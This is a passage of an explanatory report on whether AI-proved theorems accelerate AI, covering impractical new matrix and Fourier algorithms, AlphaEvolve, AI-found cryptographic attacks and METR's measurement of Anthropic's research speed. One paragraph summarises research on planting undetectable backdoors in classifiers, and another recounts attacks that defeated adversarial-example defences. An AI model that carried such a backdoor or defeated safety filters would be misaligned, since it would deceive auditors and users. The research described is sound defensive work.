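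AI is also making experiments easier. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data directly. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can search for better programs by running them, without proving anything. If AI reduces the work of running experiments as much as the work of proving theorems, developers will have less reason to switch to theory, although large training runs will still need a lot of expensive computing.

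Some theorems might also have no practical use until hardware improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help mainly at large scales, a leap in their quality won't bring an equal leap in capabilities until developers have the computing power to use them. A design that helps only at 10³⁰ operations is no use yet to a company that can run only 10²⁷, though a better learning-rate rule or optimizer could help in its next training run.

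## Faster algorithms on paper and in practice

Large AI models use most of their computing to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A theorem that made matrix multiplication faster could speed up AI without changing how models learn, so such a theorem is the most direct test of the product route. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models found methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers in which the number of steps grows more slowly with input size than in any earlier method. So far, none of these methods is faster than existing software on inputs of a realistic size.

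### Growth rates and crossover sizes

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications. Doubling n therefore requires eight times as many. Computer scientists compare algorithms by this kind of growth rate, called asymptotic complexity, and ignore constant factors.

The constant determines which method is faster on a given input. If one method takes n³ steps and another takes 1,000 × n², the second is slower until n reaches 1,000, the crossover size. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the name "galactic algorithm" for a method whose crossover size is larger than any input that occurs in practice.

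### The results of autumn 2026

In the table, log n is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach n. It is about 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

| Problem | Best cost before | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n-bit whole numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 2⁻¹⁸²) | |
| Fourier transform of n numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | About n √(log n), and no less |
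| Multiply two n-by-n matrices | n^2.3712 | n^2.25 | Proof that no exponent below 2.25 is possible |

*Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) set the previous record for multiplying whole numbers and confirmed a conjecture from 1971. Most experts believed that no algorithm could be faster. The new algorithm's exponent of log n is below 1, but the difference appears only in the 55th decimal place. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still considers the improvement enormous. The celebrated advance of 2007 gained less than a factor of log log n, which is about 5 for a number with a billion bits. The new method's advantage eventually exceeds any gain of that kind, though only for unimaginably long numbers.

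AI developers have little use for these faster multiplication algorithms, since their chips multiply numbers of at most 32 bits. According to Henry (2025), a programmer's blog, even Karatsuba's much simpler method from the 1960s only starts to save time at about 96 digits.

Every mobile phone and MRI scanner uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The day after OpenAI's release, Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the new method had no practical value "for now", but that the tiny improvement on the old limit might grow. Within weeks, people working publicly online had raised the saving in the exponent from 10⁻¹³ to about 0.003. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the right exponent is one half.

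That proof counts operations in the linear-circuit model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026) points out in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the model does not count moving data around, which takes up most of the time in real programs. The model also allows weights that are huge or numerically delicate.

The matrix result matters most for AI. The exponent for matrix multiplication had been stuck near 2.37 for decades when an OpenAI model brought it down to 9/4, or 2.25, in a paper dated October 2. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and also covered the long, thin matrices common in AI. The ordinary method takes n⁵ multiplications to multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one. The new method takes barely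 more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries to write down.

Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of the October proof could never give an exponent below 9/4. A month later OpenAI proved that no method could. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction, because a faster method could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network past a limit that OpenAI had established separately. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Researchers can now speed up exact matrix multiplication only by improving the constant and other factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

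### How the multiplication algorithm works

To multiply 1234 by 5678, you can multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and add the products that share a place value, without carrying. That gives the list 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32. Carrying from the right then turns the list into 7,006,652.

For long numbers, the slow part is making the list, because it means multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A computer can avoid this with Fourier transforms. It transforms both strings of digits, multiplies the results position by position, and transforms back. Nearly all the remaining work is in the transforms, and an ordinary fast Fourier transform of n numbers takes about log n rounds, each of which processes every number.

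Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains how the new algorithm reduces the computation the transforms need. The algorithm first arranges the numbers in a box whose side lengths are different primes. With 15 numbers, for example, item 7 goes to position (1, 2) in a 3-by-5 grid, because 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Transforming along one direction of the grid and then the other gives the transform of the whole list. The real algorithm uses many primes, so its box has many dimensions.

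The small transforms along each direction consist mainly of steps that combine two numbers at a time. By doing such steps in k directions at once, the algorithm performs what mathematicians call a k-dimensional Walsh transform. In two dimensions, this takes four numbers a, b, c and d and first forms sums and differences of neighbours,

a + b, a − b, c + d, c − d,

and then does the same in the other direction:

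a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d, a − b − c + d.

A k-dimensional Walsh transform handles 2^k numbers in k rounds, one for each dimension. The new idea is to save a few rounds by running a great many of these transforms together.

Suppose you have two sets of numbers, X and Y. You can add or subtract their numbers only when both have completed the same directions, but they don't have to start at the same stage. You can treat X as though it had already completed the first direction, provided that it ends with that direction undone and all the others done. By adding and subtracting at the right moments, you can then swap X and Y so that each finishes on the other's path, which saves two rounds. But bringing Y to a stage where it can be combined with X takes two extra rounds, so the trick gains nothing with a single pair. In a very large and carefully arranged batch, it saves slightly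 more rounds than it adds.

### Where the huge constants come from

*A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) gives exact figures for one such arrangement, which online contributors had developed for the Fourier transform. It replaces transforms that involve 239,886 directions in total with smaller transforms that involve 239,134, a reduction of about 0.3%.

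The algorithm turns 0.3% into an ever-growing advantage by applying the arrangement to its own smaller transforms, then to the smaller ones inside those, and so on. This works only if each replacement is smaller than every transform it might replace. In the original arrangement, the replacements have up to 72 directions, while some of the transforms have only 4. Yao and Liu therefore combine 11,640 copies of the arrangement in a way that multiplies their sizes. After some padding and splitting, every replacement has at most 20^11,640 directions and every transform has at least 21^11,640, a number with more than 15,000 digits. For comparison, a Fourier transform of a million numbers corresponds to about 20 directions.

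An earlier version of the arrangement needed only 7,760 copies. Yao and Liu added the rest to raise the saving in the exponent by 0.0000000059, which improved the algorithm in theory but made it even less practical. Researchers were competing to improve the exponent, so the constants are weak evidence of what they could have achieved if they had wanted a usable program.

The matrix algorithm became galactic in a similar way. OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 bound didn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, notes that the proof provides "no competitive finite matrix size". By the end of October, Pass (2026) had worked out an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, which describes it as galactic.

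Pass starts with a neat way to save multiplications of polynomials. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, and so on up to P₅. Instead of doing five multiplications, multiply A by the four differences

P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, P₃ − zP₄, P₄ − zP₅.

If you multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and the fourth by z³, then add all four, the middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z⁴AP₅. When the polynomials are short enough, these two parts don't overlap, so you can read off AP₁ and recover the other products by subtraction. Pass, following OpenAI, uses the gap between the parts to fit in most of the useful part of a sixth product. Four multiplications with slightly longer inputs then give six results.

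Pass compounds this gain by applying the trick in many variables at once, then uses the polynomials to multiply matrices. But later steps discard some of the results and can multiply the number of products by up to 64 in each round. The method saves nothing until the compounded gain outweighs these losses. According to the inequality in Pass's proof, just matching the growth rate of Volker Strassen's 1969 method would take more than 130 variables and a basic pattern for matrices with over 10²⁰⁰ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Pass wanted a simple proof, though, and a design meant to keep the pattern small could do much better.

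### Working out the crossovers

If the new Fourier transform takes C × n × √(log n) steps and the ordinary one takes n log n, the new one is faster when √(log n) is greater than C, which means log n is greater than C². For matrices, C × n^2.25 equals n³ when n^0.75 equals C, so the crossover is at n = C^(4/3).

| C | Fourier transform: numbers needed | Matrices: rows needed to beat the ordinary method | Rows needed to beat Strassen's method |
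|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 22 | 62 |
| 100 | 2^10,000 | 464 | about 3,900 |
| 1,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 240,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^(10¹²) | 100,000,000 | about 58 billion |

These values of C are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. The last column assumes that Strassen's method takes n^2.807 steps with a constant of 1.

With C = 10, the new transform needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) numbers, millions of times more data than the world stores. Even with C = 1, the gain would be modest. Maier calculates that a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples.

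Matrices are more promising because the saving is a power of n rather than a power of log n. The largest version of GPT-3, released in 2020, used matrices with 12,288 rows. At that size, the new method would beat the ordinary one if its constant C were below about 1,170. OpenAI also proved that an exact method for matrices of any fixed size needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. At 12,288 rows, this limit allows a saving of up to about 2,300 times. Even a small part of that saving would matter a great deal to AI developers, but achieving it would take an algorithm with a vastly smaller constant than the known ones.

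### Strassen's method took nineteen years

Strassen's method did come into use, and its history suggests how such an algorithm might spread. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and 18 additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so you can divide large matrices into quarters and apply the method again to each of the seven products. Ten rounds of this cut the number of multiplications by nearly three quarters.

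Adding matrices is much cheaper than multiplying them. If you count every addition and multiplication, a single round of Strassen's method already wins for matrices with more than 15 rows:

ordinary method: 2n³ − n²

one round of Strassen: 1.75n³ + 2.75n²

On a real computer the crossover is much higher, because the method must store and move many intermediate results. For almost twenty years, most specialists considered it a theoretical curiosity. In 1988 David Bailey of NASA published a version for the Cray-2 supercomputer that ran about twice as fast as the manufacturer's routine on matrices with 2,048 rows, though part of the gain came from other improvements. IBM and Cray later put the method into their mathematical software.

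The method is still used only in some settings. In 2020 Jianyu Huang and colleagues carefully adapted it to an Nvidia chip that was then popular for AI. One round of the method became faster than Nvidia's own routine once matrices reached 1,536 rows, and was at best 11% faster. The theoretical maximum speedup for one round is 8/7, or about 14%. The method also produces larger rounding errors, which is a problem for AI developers because they save time by storing numbers with very few digits. Nvidia and Google also design their AI chips around the ordinary method, which puts alternatives at a disadvantage.

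Strassen's algorithm was short to describe, faster on paper for matrices with more than 15 rows, and useful to many people from the start. It still took nineteen years to come into practical use, and then it was only partly adopted. The algorithms of 2026 will be much harder to put into practice.

### AlphaEvolve searched for faster programs

Google DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program. It then runs and scores each new version, and gives the best ones back to the models to improve further.

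One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied matrices in the training of Google's Gemini models. It split each large multiplication into blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the blocks that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind said such work used to take engineers months and now took days.

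These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Even a very large improvement to one operation can therefore do little to shorten the whole run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves ninefold each year, and at that rate a 1% gain takes less than two days. The gain is still worth having, because it would save ten million dollars on a billion-dollar training run.

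AlphaEvolve also produced a result in pure algebra. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Nobody had since found a method for ordinary numbers that used fewer and could also be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, with complex numbers, and other researchers soon obtained 48 without them. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the scheme has an exponent of 2.792, compared with Strassen's 2.807. But one round saves only 2% of the multiplications, and the discovery had nothing to do with AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini kernel, which reduced training time.

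Google was already using other discoveries by AlphaEvolve at the time of the announcement. A rule for assigning jobs to machines had been running in its data centres for over a year, and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google also planned to include a simplified arithmetic circuit in a future AI chip. In tests, a kernel for the attention mechanism in transformers ran 32% faster. By December 2025 Google was offering the system to selected companies through its cloud service.

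In August 2026 AlphaEvolve's developers and several leading specialists in matrix multiplication used it to lower the record for the matrix exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. OpenAI's model lowered the record to 2.258 about a month later.

AI has already found algorithms that shortened the training of AI models, and Google adopted them quickly. But it found them by running programs on the inputs and chips that Google uses. AI provers can search for the lowest exponent without taking the chip into account, and so far they have done so.

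### How often better algorithms matter

Matrix multiplication could be an unrepresentative example. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT compared the improvements in each of 113 families of algorithms with the improvements in computer hardware. Each family consists of the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems with a million items, 30% of families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and for a billion items, 43% had. This is a strong record for theory, because hardware improved faster in those decades than at any other time in history.

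But Sherry and Thompson estimated speeds largely from formulas for asymptotic running time, which can make a galactic algorithm look useful. They also took their problems from textbooks, which favour those that computer scientists have made progress on. The biggest gains usually came from replacing a very slow method, such as one whose running time doubles with every extra item. AI developers don't rely on methods that slow. The ordinary way of multiplying matrices is slow in theory, but chip makers have spent years making it fast.

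Their results do suggest where an AI prover might be most useful. Larger problems benefit more from better algorithms, and AI training involves some of the largest computations anyone performs. But whether a faster matrix multiplication method saves time depends on the size of the individual matrices, which are much smaller than the whole computation.

### Impractical algorithms can lead to practical ones

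Galactic algorithms sometimes have useful successors. Linear programming, which finds the best plan when resources are limited, is a well-documented example. Airlines use it to assign crews, and oil companies use it to blend fuels. From 1947, they relied on George Dantzig's simplex method, which usually works well but can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems.

In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never becomes that slow. Newspapers reported the result as a breakthrough, but on real problems the ellipsoid method was much slower than the simplex method. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a method that also had a good guarantee on its worst-case speed and was fast enough to compete with the simplex method in practice. AT&T began selling a computer system built around it in 1988, for $8.9 million, and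 the Pentagon was the first customer. Most commercial software for linear programming now includes a descendant of Karmarkar's method.

Khachiyan's algorithm never became practical for solving linear programs. Its main contribution was to show that a method guaranteed to be fast was possible, much as Shannon had shown that good codes existed before anyone could build them. It took nine years to get from Khachiyan's proof to a product, even though many companies wanted better software from the start.

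An impractical algorithm can also become useful simply because people work on bigger problems. Arnold Schönhage and Strassen published a fast way to multiply whole numbers in 1971, when few people had numbers long enough to need it. GMP, a widely used library for exact arithmetic, now switches to a version of their method for numbers with tens of thousands of digits.

Matrix multiplication is a less encouraging example. Victor Pan found a method with a lower exponent than Strassen's in 1978, and many more followed, but programmers who want a fast method for large square matrices still usually choose Strassen's. Specialists have had almost fifty years to reduce the constants in the newer methods, but most had little reason to try because journals rewarded lower exponents.

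With the exponent settled at 9/4, researchers may now try to reduce the constants, and they have much better tools for it. Pass used OpenAI's Codex extensively and took only four weeks to replace an abstract existence proof with an explicit algorithm. AI companies could have their systems look for smaller patterns, run the resulting programs and keep the fastest, as AlphaEvolve does. A company that found a practical method could probably start using it within months, since it would only need to change its own software.

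Vitalik thinks that most but not all of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic, and that attacks on encryption are the most worrying of the possible exceptions. The effect on AI training depends largely on how far C can fall. If C fell to 100, multiplying two matrices with 12,288 rows would take about a twelfth as many steps as it does now. If such multiplications took up nine tenths of training time and the saving carried over fully to real chips, training would be five to six times faster. At the ninefold yearly rate, that would equal about nine months of progress.

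## Cryptography, where the path is shortest

Some results in cryptography, the design of systems that keep information secret, have a practical effect on the day they appear. Encryption on the internet depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. If someone finds a fast solution to one of them, every system that relies on that problem becomes insecure, and the attacker may need only an ordinary computer. A faster way to multiply matrices, by contrast, has no practical effect until somebody makes it work on a real chip.

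### Building the systems took generations

Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind RSA, the best-known encryption system, in 1763. If the whole numbers a and n have no common factor except 1, then a raised to the power φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Here φ(n) is the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that have no common factor with n except 1.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT used this to let anyone encrypt a message that only one person can decrypt. That person picks two primes, for example 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, you work out 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. The secret exponent 7 works because φ(33) = 2 × 10 = 20 and 3 × 7 = 21. The two steps together raise 4 to the power 21, and by Euler's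 theorem 4²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, so 4²¹ leaves 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7. Real keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of that size.

Most of the 214 years from Euler to RSA passed before anyone wanted a public-key system. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly called for one in 1976, and Rivest and his colleagues found one within a year. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found the same method in a single evening in 1973, after hearing that a colleague was looking for one. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997.

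An elliptic curve is a curve of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. One can "add" two points on it by drawing a line through them, finding where the line meets the curve again and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis. Henri Poincaré studied this addition in 1901. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using it for encryption, because it is easy to add a point to itself many times but seems hard to work out from the result how many times it was added. Koblitz had the idea after learning that Hendrik Lenstra could use elliptic curves to factor numbers, which is a way to attack RSA encryption.

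### The theorem that broke SIDH

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line. Each person takes a secret walk from one elliptic curve to another, where each step is a map between curves. To make the walks lead to a shared key, both people also publish where their walk sends certain points. Jao and De Feo hoped that nobody could retrace a walk, even with a quantum computer.

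In 2017, a version of SIDH called SIKE entered a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced it to another round. Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key from the smallest recommended version in about an hour on a single processor core.

The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 about gluing two elliptic curves together into a surface. Roughly, the attacker guesses a small part of the secret walk, uses the published points to glue two curves together, and follows a chain of maps from the resulting surface. The final surface splits back into two curves if the guess was right, and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the two secret walks has 137 steps, with about three choices at each. That gives about 10⁶⁵ possible walks, but an attacker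 who can check a few steps at a time needs only a few hundred guesses.

Kani's theorem was 25 years old by then. SIDH didn't exist for the first 14 of those years, and it took another 11 for someone to connect the two. Jao told Ars Technica that the attack used mathematics from the 1990s and 2000s, and that somebody could have noticed it at any time. Specialists had a hint about where to look, since Christophe Petit had used the published points in 2017 to attack some variants of SIDH. But few people who studied encryption also knew the geometry of surfaces.

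The engineering took days. Castryck and Decru released a working program with their paper, and other researchers soon rewrote it in free software. Within two weeks, Damien Robert extended the attack to every version of the system and proved that it would always be fast.

| Mathematics | Published | Need or target appeared | Match | First working use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem, for RSA | 1763 | 1976 | 1977 | 1980s |
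| Addition on elliptic curves, for encryption | 1901 | 1976 | 1985 | 1990s |
| Kani's theorem, for breaking SIDH | 1997 | 2011 | 2022 | The same week |

Attackers have less engineering to do than builders because the system's designers have already done most of it. A standard specifies every detail of the target, and a program that recovers the key proves the attack works. This also suits AI systems, which can test an attack by running it. An AI that knew both the mathematics and the cryptography might have found the SIDH attack in 2011, 11 years before it was found, whereas speeding up the engineering would have saved at most a few days.

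The attack exposed little or no real traffic. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on internet connections in 2019, they combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. About eight months after the attack, researchers used Kani's theorem to design a new digital signature scheme.

Many attacks are much less complete. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for giving files short fingerprints. Producing two files with the same fingerprint would take fewer steps than SHA-1's designers had intended, but still too many to carry out at the time, and nobody did it until 2017.

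### AI finds weaknesses

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Mythos Preview model. Neither attack affected a system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data.

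Two factoring records in September came from better engineering alone. The record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The best known method for factoring such a number n on ordinary computers takes very roughly

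exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

steps. By this formula an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number about 30 times as much again. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. But a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. Engineering can finish off a system that is already weak, while breaking the current standard on ordinary computers would take new mathematics.

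At the end of November, Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. An AI system had found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, describes the computation required as galactic. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of the standards, and the older attacks, though also hopeless, require much less computation. One reason is that the new algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each structured block, whereas the standards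 keep that size fixed and gain security by using more blocks.

The mathematicians who built the theory of lattices had assumed that the structured problems were about as hard as they looked. An AI refuted that assumption, at least for quantum computers, but the standards remained as secure in practice as before, because a refutation has an immediate effect only if it gives an attack that works at the sizes people use. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether any will reach practical sizes. The group also mentions that OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain search problems are, has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. Researchers applied that result quickly, but again the gain is only in how fast the running time grows with the size of the problem.

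Other discoveries are more worrying. On December 2, the US agencies ONCD, NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that several well-connected people have guessed which algorithms are at risk, but neither the companies nor the government has named any.

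*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. If so, the attacks are close to practical, unlike the one on lattices. People reacted to them before anyone outside a small circle had read a proof. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, carried by Geo News, 2026) says that the December 2 announcement set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, and led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to newer encryption.

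### A pause at the government's request

According to the same Reuters report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. One of the report's two anonymous sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October and had lost nearly two months' work. The agency was also considering a right to see important findings first and security clearances for people who do such research.

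VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

A government has a strong reason to intervene when a theorem can become a weapon within days. Intervention can delay the technology for everyone who learns of the mathematics through publication, as it did with Cocks's method, but it may do little to delay rivals who can find the same result themselves. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. The case for a pause is that foreign spies might steal an unfinished attack and complete it, which VandeHei lists among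 intelligence officials' fears.

### Replacing the old encryption

A system can lose its security in a day, but restoring it takes much longer. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and break elliptic-curve encryption. Nobody had such a computer, so replacing the vulnerable encryption was not urgent.

| Step | Date | Years since Shor's result |
|---|---|---|
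| NIST asks for replacements | 2016 | 22 |
| NIST publishes the first three standards | 2024 | 30 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems | First half of 2027 | 33 |
| Google's target | 2029 | 35 |
| US deadline for sensitive civilian systems | End of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 36–37 |
| Earlier US target | 2035 | 41 |

President Biden set the 2035 target in a 2022 memorandum, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). President Trump brought it forward in June 2026 with an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). In December NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster still.

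Some parts are easy to change. Google switched on post-quantum key agreement by default in its Chrome browser in 2024, and by late 2025 this kind of key agreement protected most human web traffic through Cloudflare. The change was easy because browsers update themselves and a few companies run a large share of the servers. Signatures take longer because they involve certificates and devices from many suppliers. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

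Soghoian compares the move to fixing computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that rushed changes can take important systems down.

Replacing the encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If an agency uses the old method until the end of 2030 and its messages must stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes practical before the end of 2040 can still reveal some of them too soon.

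If takeoff lasts one to three years, these dates mean that a company that controls its own systems could repair them in time, but much of government and industry could not. A mathematical attack could therefore arrive early in takeoff and still matter at the end. This is a clear exception to the argument that new mathematics comes too late.

### Whether one theorem could switch off an AI system

Four conditions made the SIDH attack so fast, or would have made it damaging if people had relied on the system. The table applies them to AI.

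| Condition | Internet encryption | AI training | Filters on AI systems | Encryption of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People already rely on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It depends on an unproved mathematical claim | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Refuting the claim could yield an attack that runs on existing machines | Yes | No | No claim to refute | Yes |
| A single failure can be enough | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

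AI training fails the test because developers rely on measurements. Models trained with Adam kept working after researchers found the error in its convergence proof. If a prover showed that gradient descent can fail badly in theory, developers would likewise keep using it, because they already know that it works on the networks they train.

The closest thing in AI to cryptography's hardness assumptions is the scaling law. Companies spend billions of dollars because they expect larger training runs to keep reducing errors. A proof that progress must stop at a certain size would change those plans at once if people believed it. But the proof would have to rest on assumptions about the data and the network, and developers could reasonably doubt those assumptions until they had trained a model large enough to check. Engineers can't test the hardness of factoring this way, because failing to break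 a key shows only that the methods they tried didn't work.

A theorem that improves training is more like RSA than like the attack on SIDH, because someone has to use it to build a better system. That can be quick when the theorem only changes a setting, such as the learning rate, but developers would still test the change first.

Safety measures look more like encryption, because attackers search for a single weak point. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against images altered to fool a classifier. Days after a leading conference accepted the defences, they published attacks that defeated six of them completely and one partly. They did this by working out why the usual search for harmful images was failing and searching in a better way, not by refuting a theorem. The same is true of most attacks on the filters that stop chatbots from helping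 with weapons. These filters don't rest on a precise mathematical claim, so an attacker has little need of a prover.

A few safety problems depend directly on cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest developer could train a classifier that behaves normally until it receives an input with a secret signature. An auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find the backdoor without forging a signature, so a mathematical attack on the signature scheme would help the defender. Nobody is known to have used this construction in a commercial model.

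The most direct connection is the theft of AI models. Companies encrypt a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, when they store them or send them between data centres. A thief who broke that encryption could copy in hours a model that had taken months to train. Reuters' sources mention estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, so a stolen model might advance a Chinese company by about three months, or a quarter of a one-year takeoff. Most thieves, though, would find it easier to bribe an employee or exploit a bug in the company's software.

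## What AI companies' own data show

If theorems proved by AI were already speeding up AI research, the companies that run the provers would probably benefit first. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures showing that their own research had sped up a lot, and Anthropic let outsiders examine its records. Staff mostly credit faster coding and more experiments, and the speed-up began months before most of the new theorems were proved. The figures therefore give little support to the product route. They are more relevant to the skill route, since the abilities that make a good prover may also make a good research assistant.

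### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models and its computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of these researchers thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade.

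Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report how much the answer depends on the method.

| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
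| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

METR thought most of the other assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly just before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

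METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI its pace would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

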